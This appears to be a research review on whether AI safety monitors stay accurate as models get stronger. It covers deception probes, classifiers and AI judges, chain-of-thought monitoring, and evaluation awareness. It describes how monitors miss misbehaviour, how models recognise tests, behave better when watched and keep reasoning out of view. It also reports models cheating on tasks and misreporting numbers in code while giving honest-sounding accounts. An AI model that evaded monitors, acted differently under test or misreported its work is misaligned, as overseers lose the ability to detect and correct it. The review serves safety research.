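*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Performance improved smoothly and predictably with falling pretraining loss on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, performance was noisy, got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly or showed no trend. The pattern also depended on details of the experiment. On a test of common-sense questions, one research group's models followed a clean trend, while another group's alternately improved and worsened.

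Later studies report more success. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) forecasts benchmark accuracy for models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation as those used in the fit, with an average error below 3 percentage points. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network instead of a fixed formula to extend each task's curve. Its average error on 66 tasks was 2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard formula. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), a model trained with eight times the computation of any in the fit matched the predicted curves for both loss and downstream performance. These results are consistent with the 39% figure, because forecasts can succeed on tasks where small models already show a clear trend and fail on the rest. When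 fitting its law, the first of these studies excluded models that scored less than 5 points above chance.

Probe error seems to change more regularly with model size than performance on most of the 46 tasks does, since it fell as size increased in every model family and dataset Wu and Wei tried. But they trained and tested each probe on the same kind of data, which removes one common source of irregular results.

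The forecast also depends on how thoroughly the small models are tuned. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that small language models are much more sensitive than large ones to training settings such as the learning rate. They could not recover a reliable scaling law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size. With 256 combinations they got an accurate one, although small errors still compounded when they extended it to larger models. If the same is true of probes, a developer who tunes them poorly on small models will overestimate the error there, fit too steep a slope, and overestimate the probe's accuracy on the large model. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) adds that uncertainty about the slope matters more the further the forecast extends beyond the fitted models.

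Developers cannot fit a curve to a behaviour that small models never show. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a way round this for benchmarks that small models fail completely. The researchers gave models eleven levels of hints, so that even the weaker ones got some answers right, then modelled accuracy as a function of both scale and hints to estimate how a larger model would do without hints. A developer might similarly instruct small models to misbehave, but probes trained on instructed lying have often failed on other kinds of lie.

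### Probes for what a model knows or intends

Wu and Wei's labels describe the text a model reads, not what the model believes or plans. In the sycophancy dataset, both examples in a pair contain the same agreeable reply, and the label records whether the user's claim is false. In the jailbreak and prompt-injection datasets, both examples end with the same refusal. Larger models know more facts and are better at recognizing disguised attacks, so their activations should separate these examples better. There is no such reason to expect that a larger model's plan to deceive would be easier to detect from its activations.

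*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) used probes to distinguish test prompts from ordinary use in 15 models, and reported that the signal grew with model size as a power law. It excluded Qwen models from the main analysis, citing concerns that they had been exposed to test data, and the Qwen results did not follow the trend.

Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, repeated the test with more sizes per family and found no simple law. In Gemma 2, AUROC fell from 0.76 at 2 billion parameters to 0.59 at 27 billion. In Qwen2.5, the family with the most regular results in Wu and Wei's study, it rose to 0.79 at 3 billion parameters and then dropped. A power law fitted to Manek's three smallest Qwen2.5 models would have predicted AUROCs of 0.83, 0.85 and 0.87 at 7, 14 and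 32 billion parameters, but Manek measured 0.69, 0.75 and 0.73. Two checks found no evidence that the models had memorised the test.

The most informative layer also moved, from near the end of the network in the Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to near the start in the two largest. For false statements, Wu and Wei had found it between 64% and 80% of the way through the network at every size. A layer chosen on small models could therefore work on larger ones for one property but not for another.

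The two studies also differ in method. Manek built each probe from 203 pairs of prompts and tested it on a separate dataset, whereas Wu and Wei used up to a million labels and matching test data. Manek's irregular results may come from the small amount of data or the change of dataset rather than anything specific to evaluation awareness.

Training data can create a false trend across model sizes. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), deception probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters were almost perfect on clean data but collapsed when the writing style changed, and they seemed to work worse on larger models. After the researchers added varied styles to the training data, the probes reached an average AUROC of about 0.98 on unseen styles on both a 4-billion- and a 27-billion-parameter model, and the apparent effect of size disappeared. Seemingly minor choices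 can also have a large effect. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* attributes 70.6% of the variation in performance among 2,000 deception probes to the wording of the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, measured how much mismatched training data reduces probe performance on a single model with 24 billion parameters. Simple probes trained on other data had an average AUROC of 0.47 on four types of lie. Probes that read the model's response to a follow-up question and were trained on half of each test set averaged 0.93 on the other half. Wu and Wei's laws predict the second kind of result, where the developer already has labelled examples of what the probe must catch.

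*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) covers the widest range of model sizes. The study used probes during training to decide which of a model's answers needed an expensive check for lies, with a new probe fitted to each of five Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. When the threshold was set so that the probe flagged 99% of lies in the training data, undetected lies fell from 34% of the trained model's answers at the smallest size to 14% at the largest. This trend is encouraging, but it reflects the whole training process and not just the probe, because the models had learned from a simulated reviewer that rated an undetected lie above the truth.

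The benefit of size also depended on training the probe on data that matched the test data. At 90% recall, a probe trained and tested on the same dataset wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest answers on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 1.9% on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Probes trained on two other datasets flagged 3.7% and 14% on the Llama model, and between 43% and 67% on the Qwen model. The lies in these tests could always be identified from the conversation, so Hollinsworth and colleagues expect monitors that read the text to do better than probes on them.

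## Do text classifiers and AI judges stay accurate as the models they read get stronger?

Unlike probes, text classifiers and AI judges read only text, so a developer can use them unchanged on a new model. But a stronger model writes different text, and that alone can make these monitors less accurate.

Longer outputs give a classifier more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose it scores an output in chunks and wrongly flags one harmless chunk in 1,000. If its errors are independent, it raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless answers with 10 chunks, but on 18% of harmless agent transcripts with 200 chunks. Raising the threshold to prevent this lowers recall. A stronger model's answers may also be too technical for an older judge. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) argues that more sophisticated answers require stronger judges. And if the new model can cause a kind of harm that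 is missing from the classifier's training examples, the classifier may score it as harmless.

### Separate classifiers and shared activations

A developer can keep a classifier from falling behind the model it monitors by building it from that model. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, compared this approach with separate classifiers. The researchers trained separate classifiers of several sizes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought help with biological weapons. They used the same prompts to train probes on the largest model's activations. They also retrained only the last layer of that model as a classifier, which reuses the earlier layers' computation.

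Each classifier's score is its recall at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. The costs in the table are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the true figures private.

| Classifier built on the largest model | Extra computation, as a share of that model's | Separate classifiers with similar performance |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer retrained | 4% | One costing 25% |
| Probe using a moving average over tokens | 0.1% | Between those costing 2% and 9% |
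| Probe averaging over all tokens | 0.1% | None: worse than the smallest, costing 0.6% |

The test included disguises absent from the training data and about 2,500 prompts from people who had tried to break an earlier system. The last-layer classifiers matched some separate classifiers on this test but did noticeably worse than them on data like the training set. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think the larger underlying model helped the last-layer classifiers generalise to unfamiliar attacks. A developer who compared classifiers only on familiar data might have rejected the last-layer ones, even though they generalised better to new attacks.

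A probe, which is a classifier that uses the monitored model's own activations, can improve as that model improves, but the developer has to refit it for each release. A separate classifier can be kept across releases but doesn't improve with the model. The study doesn't show which approach would be more accurate on a stronger model, because all of its classifiers read only the user's prompts, and a stronger model differs mainly in its answers. The attackers also didn't know about these classifiers. An attacker who could target them directly might evade a probe more easily than a separate classifier, because the probe is part of the model under attack.

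### Harms missing from the training data

Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, tested whether training on one kind of harm helps a monitor detect another. They trained Qwen3 models with 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters to give a single-token answer to a yes-or-no question about a text. They then asked the models whether an AI agent had taken a dangerous action that nobody requested. Both the question and the kind of text differed from those used in training.

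Training only on conversations about cyberattacks produced 75% of the improvement that came from training on agent transcripts. Less similar training data helped less. Combining the cyberattack conversations with agent transcripts worked better than using the transcripts alone, even when the conversations outnumbered the transcripts 14 to 1. A developer who has only a few examples of misbehaviour from a new model can therefore supplement them with older examples of related harms.

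The training also caused two kinds of error, which Martin and Roger call "overflowing" and "sticking". In overflowing, a model trained to detect cyberattacks also flagged chemical harm and misinformation when it was asked only about cyberattacks. In sticking, the model ignored a new question, such as whether the user was French, and kept answering yes to conversations about cyberattacks. It had answered the question about the user correctly before the training.

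Sticking is a particular problem for AI judges because developers expect to be able to update a judge by rewriting its prompt. If a new model poses a new danger, a heavily trained judge may keep applying the old rule even after developers rewrite its prompt. Martin and Roger largely fixed both errors by then training the classifier on general instructions, with only a small loss of accuracy on the original task.

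The study behind the 75% figure varied the type of harm and the type of text but didn't compare texts from weaker and stronger models, so the figure doesn't estimate how well a classifier transfers to a stronger model.

### Judges trained on weaker models' answers

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. They divided models into a weaker group, which solved 17–26% of a set of competition mathematics problems, and a stronger group, which solved 42–50%. They then trained judges to pick the correct answer from a pair with one right and one wrong. Both answers came from the same model, so the judge couldn't succeed by recognising the better model's style. A judge scored a point only if it chose correctly when shown the answers in both orders.

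Researchers trained three models with 8 to 24 billion parameters as judges, using three methods for each. All nine judges trained on weaker models' answers were less accurate on stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. On a set of exam questions from many subjects, the drop was only 0.1 to 1.8 points.

The average drop of 3.6 points on mathematics may reflect the judges' unfamiliarity with stronger models' answers as well as the difficulty of judging them. Singh and colleagues also trained nine judges on the stronger group's answers, and eight of them did worse on the weaker group's answers, with an average drop of 1.6 points across all nine. If difficulty were the only cause, they should have done better. If unfamiliarity lowers accuracy equally in both directions, and difficulty lowers it on stronger answers as much as it raises it on weaker ones, then unfamiliarity accounts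 for about 2.6 of the 3.6 points and difficulty for about 1.0.

Developers can remove this unfamiliarity by retraining their judges. Judges trained on the stronger group's answers were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate on such answers than judges trained on the weaker group's. Developers can also train their existing judges further instead of starting again. When Singh and colleagues did this with stronger answers, using one training method, the drop in accuracy shrank from 5.5 to 2.9 points for one judge, from 3.2 to 0.8 for another and from 1.6 to 0.4 for the third.

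New questions reduced the judges' accuracy more than new models did. On average, judges were 4.9 points less accurate on mathematics problems missing from their training than on new answers to familiar problems. A stronger model may bring both changes at once, because people will ask it for things they didn't ask of its predecessor.

These judges assessed whether answers were correct, not whether they were safe. They also always had a right answer to compare with a wrong one, whereas a monitor usually sees a single output. No model in the stronger group had more than 70 billion parameters, so the gap in ability between judge and model could be much wider in practice.

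### How many human labels a judge can save

To estimate how often a new model behaves unsafely before releasing it, a developer can have people label a sample of its responses. This is slow and expensive, so the developer may want an AI judge to label most of them instead. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge no more accurate than the model it assesses can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

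An uncorrected judge can rank models backwards. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and marks a model's answer as correct if it matches its own. Model A answers the same 80 correctly plus 5 more, and model B answers them correctly plus 15 more. Each model loses a mark for every extra question it gets right, because its answer differs from the judge's. A therefore scores 95 and B scores 85, although B is the better model. In a less artificial test, Llama-3-70B answered 79% of exam questions correctly, but using its answers as the key badly scrambled the ranking of the ten best models.

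A developer can correct the judge's average verdict by having humans label a random sample of responses. The developer measures the judge's average error against these labels, then subtracts it from the judge's average verdict on a much larger set of responses. The result is right on average, but imprecise if the labeled sample is small.

How much the judge helps depends on the correlation ρ between its verdicts and the human labels. With unlimited verdicts from the judge, each human label is worth at most

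1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels used without a judge. Dorner and colleagues show that no other unbiased method can do better with the same random sample. They then prove that ρ² is at most one half whenever the judge agrees with people no more often than the model gives a good answer. The formula then gives 1 / (1 − ½) = 2, so each human label is worth at most two.

For example, suppose a model gives 900 safe responses and 100 unsafe ones. A judge that makes 100 errors agrees with the human labels 90% of the time, which is also the share of responses that are safe. At best, it flags all 100 unsafe responses and wrongly flags 100 safe ones. Half of its flags are then wrong, which limits how closely its verdicts follow the human labels.

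| Judge's errors on 1,000 responses | ρ² | Value of one human label | Labels needed to match 1,000 without a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 false alarms, no misses | 0.44 | 1.8 | 556 |
| 45 false alarms, 55 misses | 0.18 | 1.2 | 824 |
| 10 false alarms, 10 misses | 0.79 | 4.8 | 210 |

The first two judges agree with people equally often, but the second saves far fewer labels. The third makes a fifth as many errors, so the limit of two does not apply to it.

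Dorner and colleagues had in mind judges less capable than the models they assess, but the condition in their proof concerns only error rates. When unsafe behaviour is rare, even a very capable judge can meet it. If 100 of 100,000 conversations are unsafe, the model behaves safely 99.9% of the time. A monitor with 75% recall and a 1% false positive rate agrees with human labels only 99% of the time, which is less than 99.9%, so the limit applies. By their formula, each human label used with this monitor is only as useful as 1.05 labels without it.

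The proof covers only labels on randomly chosen responses. A developer could save more by having people check a larger share of the responses the judge flagged, but those people would still have to read many unflagged responses to find out what the judge missed.

In practice, AI judges often saved fewer human labels than the theory allows. When Dorner and colleagues tested leading models as judges on exam questions, the judges cut the number of human labels needed by less than half in every case except the assessment of Llama-2-7B, a much weaker model. This was true even when GPT-4 assessed Llama-3-70B, which was less accurate than GPT-4. Judges that gave probabilities rather than yes-or-no verdicts saved somewhat more labels.

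*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that correcting a cheap judge's bias could find the best items in a ranking for less money than a frontier model, although only the frontier model found all of them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and lets them differ between types of output. To use such a correction on a stronger model, a developer would need error rates that are accurate for that model's outputs, and rates measured on its predecessor may not be.

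### Mistakes that judges and models share

A developer could respond to these limits by using a stronger judge, but that judge may make the same mistakes as the model it assesses. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar two models' mistakes are, beyond what chance would produce given their accuracy.

A simple version of the measure counts the questions on which both models are right or both are wrong. If two models are each right 90% of the time and err independently, this happens on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If it actually happens on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, where 0 means their errors are independent and 1 means they agree completely. The full measure also accounts for each model's confidence and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

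Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers to exam questions without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was right more often on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% compared with 41%). This bias tended to be stronger in smaller judges.

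A judge from another company may still make the same mistakes as the model it watches. Goel and colleagues compared more than 100 open-weight models and found that mistakes became more similar across developers as models became more capable. A newer judge could therefore be more accurate on average than the one it replaces, but more likely to overlook the particular errors of the model it watches.

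Shared mistakes also make combinations of monitors less effective. If two monitors each miss 10% of unsafe cases, 1% of unsafe cases get past both when their misses are independent, but 5.5% do when their misses have a correlation of 0.5. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used a low-compute classifier to screen prompts for a high-compute one. The pair sometimes did slightly better than the high-compute classifier alone, which the researchers attribute to the two making different mistakes.

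Other experiments by Goel and colleagues give some support for using weaker judges. The researchers trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. Before this training, the smaller models were on average 4.1 percentage points more accurate than the larger ones. The larger models then gained 7.4 points, and improved most when the two models' mistakes differed. A small model can thus be a useful guide to a larger one on a narrow task. However, all of these similarity measurements come from tests with known answers, and models that make the same mistakes on those tests may not overlook the same dangers.

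### Monitoring written reasoning

An AI judge can often detect more if it also reads the reasoning a model writes before acting. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a task. OpenAI measured this with 13 evaluations. In some, researchers changed the model's situation, such as by adding a hint to a question, and checked whether the monitor could tell that the change had affected the answer. In others, the monitor had to identify which of several known methods solved the problem, or whether the model had cheated.

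OpenAI's score is the product of two rates, which in a simple yes-or-no test are recall and the share of harmless cases that the monitor clears. A monitor with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate scores 0.81, while one with 75% recall and a 1% false positive rate scores 0.74. A developer who blocks answers automatically might well prefer the second, so a high score doesn't mean that a monitor is suitable for that use.

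Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did much better than those that read only actions and answers. OpenAI found most of the reasoning models it tested fairly easy to monitor overall, but monitoring was very difficult on one test of sycophancy.

OpenAI trained a series of models across a hundredfold range of pretraining computation and compared them at equal levels of ability. A small model that reasoned at length was generally easier to monitor than a larger one that reached the same level with less reasoning, possibly because larger models can do more of their reasoning in their activations, where the judge can't read it. A developer could choose the smaller model and accept more computation and slightly lower ability, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax".

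A stronger target model may therefore be easier or harder to monitor, depending on how it became stronger. Longer reasoning makes a model easier to monitor, but a larger model tends to be harder to monitor than a smaller one of equal ability. The monitor's accuracy could even change without a new model, if the developer tests the monitor on long reasoning and then shortens the reasoning to save money.

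Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, did little harm to monitorability in two of OpenAI's large training runs, where it rose at first and then changed little. Two runs are limited evidence, though, and a much larger run might behave differently. The evidence on model size is also limited, because OpenAI trained each model in the series only once and one of them fell well off the trend. OpenAI later released the code for its score and some of the evaluations, but not those that rely on private or restricted data, so outsiders can repeat only part of the work.

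OpenAI also compared many judges on outputs from the same model, GPT-5 Thinking. More capable judges generally did better, and reasoning judges improved when they had more time to think. In a test on another model, o4-mini, extra time helped the judge more if it could read the model's reasoning. A developer with a weaker judge can therefore make up some of the difference by giving it more time. The developer can also ask the monitored model a follow-up question, such as whether it did anything "sketchy", and have the judge read the reasoning behind the reply. This improved monitorability, especially for models that had reasoned only briefly. Reading only the reply helped less.

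Developers can also train models to be easier to monitor, and *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes methods for doing this. But training can also teach a model to pass its monitor's checks without behaving any better.

More recent evidence suggests that larger models depend more on what they write, at least when a task requires many steps. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, had 25 models track four lettered boxes as pairs swapped places. The models wrote down the new arrangement after every swap. Xin then replaced one written arrangement with a wrong one and let the model continue. If the final answer matched the altered arrangement, the model was relying on its written steps.

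The smallest Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion parameters, followed the alteration 16–18% of the time, and the largest, with 14 billion, followed it 97–100% of the time. This gap was partly because small models often lost track of the boxes regardless of the text. But reliance also increased with size among the more capable models when Xin counted only problems on which the model had made no mistake before the altered step. Training beyond the base model made almost no difference at 4 billion parameters and above.

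In the same experiment, even the largest models did no better than chance on problems with four or more swaps when they wrote no steps. On problems with only two swaps, however, accuracy without written steps rose from 9% in the smallest instruction-trained Qwen3 model to 58% in the largest. As models grow, they may be able to plan simple misbehaviour without writing anything down, while longer plans would still appear in their written steps.

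Xin tested no model above 14 billion parameters, and the prompt told the models what to write at each step, a format that real misbehaviour does not follow. A model could also follow its written steps faithfully but leave out its reason for taking them. Xin cites a study of twelve reasoning models in which training method and model family predicted better than size whether a model admitted to using a hint. Xin also reports that *MonitorBench*, another 2026 study, found more capable models harder to monitor overall. Monitors in that study did better when the information that decided the outcome had shaped the model's intermediate reasoning as well as its final answer.

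## Do tests stay valid when the model can tell it is being tested?

A model may recognise a test without saying so in its written reasoning. If recognising the test also makes it behave better, developers will see fewer unsafe cases in tests than in real use, and the ones they see may be unusually easy to catch.

Suppose a target model produces 100 unsafe transcripts in real use, half with crude misbehaviour and half with subtle misbehaviour. A monitor like the one in the earlier example, which misses 40% of subtle misbehaviour and nothing else, misses 20 of the 100. The developer then tests the model on the same number of similar tasks. The model recognises the test and holds back 90% of the subtle misbehaviour, but the crude misbehaviour continues as before because it consists of mistakes. The tests produce 55 unsafe transcripts, of which the monitor misses 2, so the measured miss rate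 is 3.6% instead of 20%. Running more tests would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error. If the model held back 90% of the crude misbehaviour instead, the measured miss rate would be too high, at 36%.

Test awareness makes a test less valid only if the model can tell tests from real use, does so without being asked, and changes its behaviour as a result. Each of these conditions needs its own evidence.

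### Whether models can tell

In the best-known measurement, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked nine leading models whether each of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources came from a test or from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that study's best AUROC as 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) gives the figure for people as about 0.92.

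Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 transcripts, many of them from newer tests. AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Google's rose from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.87 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Anthropic comparison is between Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and the much larger Opus 4.6, so it does not separate the effects of age and size.

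They also found two sources of bias in such measurements. First, Needham and colleagues had chosen five questions that worked well on GPT-4.1 and put them to every model, which understated some models' AUROC by up to 0.08. Second, the transcripts of real use came from several models, and every judge rated those from Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like. Which model wrote a transcript explained 11% of the variation in scores, enough to change the ranking of the judges.

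Models from the same company tend to get better at recognizing tests with each release, but size alone is a poor predictor of this ability. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on 37 open-weight models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty-four did better than chance, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.71. Models with 2 billion parameters or fewer were close to chance. A tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07 to AUROC, while training a model to follow instructions added between 0.05 and 0.17.

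*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* bases its power law on a generous measure, the distance of AUROC from 0.5 at each model's best layer. A probe that ranked the prompts in reverse would also count as evidence of awareness. Manek, whose probes did not follow a power law, also asked the models directly. The smallest Llama model answered correctly only 51% of the time, although a probe on it had an AUROC of 0.87. A probe can therefore find information in the activations that the model doesn't use when asked.

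Some probes meant to detect test awareness may detect only the format of the prompt. Devbunova trained probes on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to separate standard test questions from ordinary chats. When real users' requests were reworded as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. It also missed every test item written as conversation. Training on tests and chats in both formats reduced the false alarms to 7.2%. But the conversational test items all came from one dataset, so the improved probe may partly have learned to recognise that dataset.

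### Whether they notice without being asked

Researchers usually measure a model's spontaneous awareness of being tested by having an AI judge look for statements such as "this is probably a test" in its reasoning. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) compared this method with asking GPT-5.2 directly, using OpenAI's tests and real ChatGPT conversations.

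| Measure | In tests | In real use |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of GPT-5.2, when asked, calls the transcript a test | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
| The model's reasoning states that it is in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| The model reasons about how others oversee or grade it | 0.84–76% | 0.12% |

GPT-5.2 could identify nearly every test when asked, but it mentioned alignment tests much less often in its reasoning. The rate of these mentions is a lower bound on how often it noticed a test without being asked, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

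Models can get better at identifying tests when asked while spontaneously mentioning them less often. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute for two successive Claude models. When the institute asked after the interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Over the same two models, the rate of spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A developer who tracked only spontaneous mentions would have wrongly concluded that evaluation awareness was declining.

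Activations might reveal awareness that a model doesn't state, but researchers have had little success using them to detect it on individual prompts. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built probes for six open-weight models. Each probe separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 at its best layer, but its scores barely predicted which prompts would lead the model to mention a test, with a correlation below 0.19 in every model. These mentions were also hard to predict because they were rare. A judge found no sign of awareness in at least 94% of each model's answers.

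Donnelly and colleagues tried to create a better label. They trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it believed it was being tested, and not to mention that belief in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the sign from earlier activations using ten probes, 22 readings from the Jacobian lens, and a language model trained to answer questions about activations. None of these methods did consistently better than chance.

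Their label is imperfect. When told that it belonged to the family of models that uses the sign, the organism added the sign to 99.7% of its answers to one set of exam questions but only 5% of its answers to a set of harmful requests. It also added the sign to 15% of its answers to ordinary users. The experiment is therefore mainly about recognising exam questions, which should be easier than recognising a realistic safety test.

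### What the companies report

Anthropic's recent models have shown more awareness of being tested. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic had an AI investigator examine the model's internal activity during safety audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the investigator found the model treating the situation as a test, and this shaping a choice, in 43% of transcripts. The figures for three earlier models were 32% to 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic did not estimate how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The percentage also depends on internal readings like those that failed in Donnelly and colleagues' experiment, although Anthropic's methods may work better.

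Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's stated awareness of being tested was significantly higher than in earlier models but had "only modest behavioral effects" so far. Stated awareness may also become less informative if models can keep it out of their reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 ranks the model among the most capable Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning.

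The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. This figure and the one for Mythos come from different tests and use different definitions of awareness, so they don't show which model is more aware. Six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should weigh that absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

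Companies sometimes decide that a test is unusable because the model can tell it is being tested. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation for withholding full results on scenarios designed to tempt Claude Haiku 4.5 into blackmail, murder or framing someone. The model often said it was being tested. Because the scenarios were so similar, Anthropic expected that it had also recognised the others as tests without saying so.

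### Whether behaviour changes

The evidence that awareness changes behaviour is mixed. Bharadwaj summarises work by the research company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, which found that stating that they are being tested makes newer open-weight models look safer than they are. Donnelly and colleagues cite another 2026 study in which adding or removing such statements had at most small effects on open-weight models' answers. Awareness itself could still have a larger effect, since the model may have settled on its behaviour before mentioning the test.

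Nayan and colleagues changed what they told 35 models about the situation. Average compliance with harmful requests was 18.0%. It fell to 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when the prompt said that the situation was real. If models were cautious only because they expected a test, telling them that the situation was real should have made them less cautious. Perhaps both statements made the request seem more serious.

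The effect may also depend on what the model thinks the test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) examined the reasoning of Qwen3-32B on 55 prompts that often made it suspect a test. The model's compliance rate was 24 to 46 percentage points higher when it thought the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it thought the user was testing its boundaries. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of ability could therefore look more dangerous than it is.

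The clearest sign that two successive models respond differently to being told about a test comes from a small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026). The models did a task that offered an obvious opportunity to cheat, with or without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Adding the line reduced Claude Fable 5.1's cheating rate from 57% to 53% of runs, and Claude Fable 5.2's from 34% to 7%. The result covers one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The experiment measures how the models respond when told about the test, not whether they would have recognised it on their own.

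Fable 5.2's remaining misbehaviour was also harder to recognise. Across a wider set of tasks, the model misreported numbers used in its code, but its accounts of its work sounded honest, so peralice at first thought some of the alarms were errors in the automated grader. The model also still cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, so its good behaviour in obvious traps did not extend to less obvious opportunities to cheat.

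### Making tests more realistic

One response is to make tests look more like real use, but developers need to check whether they have succeeded. To do this, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) measures how often the model mentions being tested. Apart from jailbreak tests, Beam did so about as often in safety tests as on prompts from real use. The report warns that a lack of such statements is not evidence that the model is unaware.

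Adding detail to a test may also fail to make it convincing. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness of being tested depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the scenario was.

Agents are especially hard to test realistically because they use files, websites and other software that respond to their actions. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to imitate those responses, then had a GPT-5.4 judge compare a real transcript with an imitated one and pick the real one. When the imitator had no extra information, the judge chose the imitation 11.6% of the time. When the imitator had access to the code, past tool responses and similar records, the judge chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected from guessing. But the model under test was GPT-5.5, which might detect flaws that a GPT-5.4 judge missed, so the realism check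 has the same problem as a monitor calibrated on a weaker model.

### Replaying real usage

Developers can reuse real conversations instead of inventing tests. Williams and colleagues took conversations between users and an earlier ChatGPT model, removed everything after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. On all three measures in the table above, GPT-5.2's test awareness in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of its level in real use.

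They then used replays to forecast how often new models would misbehave after release, and checked the forecasts against real traffic. Among types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction of change right 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. The largest error was for using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the rate in real traffic was 35.2. The largest errors came mainly from a mismatch between the replay software and the real product.

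Replays can't include requests that users will make only once a stronger model is available. They also tend to miss rare failures, because a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. The same AI judges counted misbehaviour in the replays and in real traffic, so monitors calibrated on even a perfect forecast would not account for cases the judges miss.

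### Reducing the internal signal

Researchers can also try to make a model treat a test as real use by steering it, which means altering its activations while it answers. They find a direction in the activations that separates tests from real use, then push the activations towards the real-use side. If the model misbehaves more with steering, the test without steering may have understated its misbehaviour.

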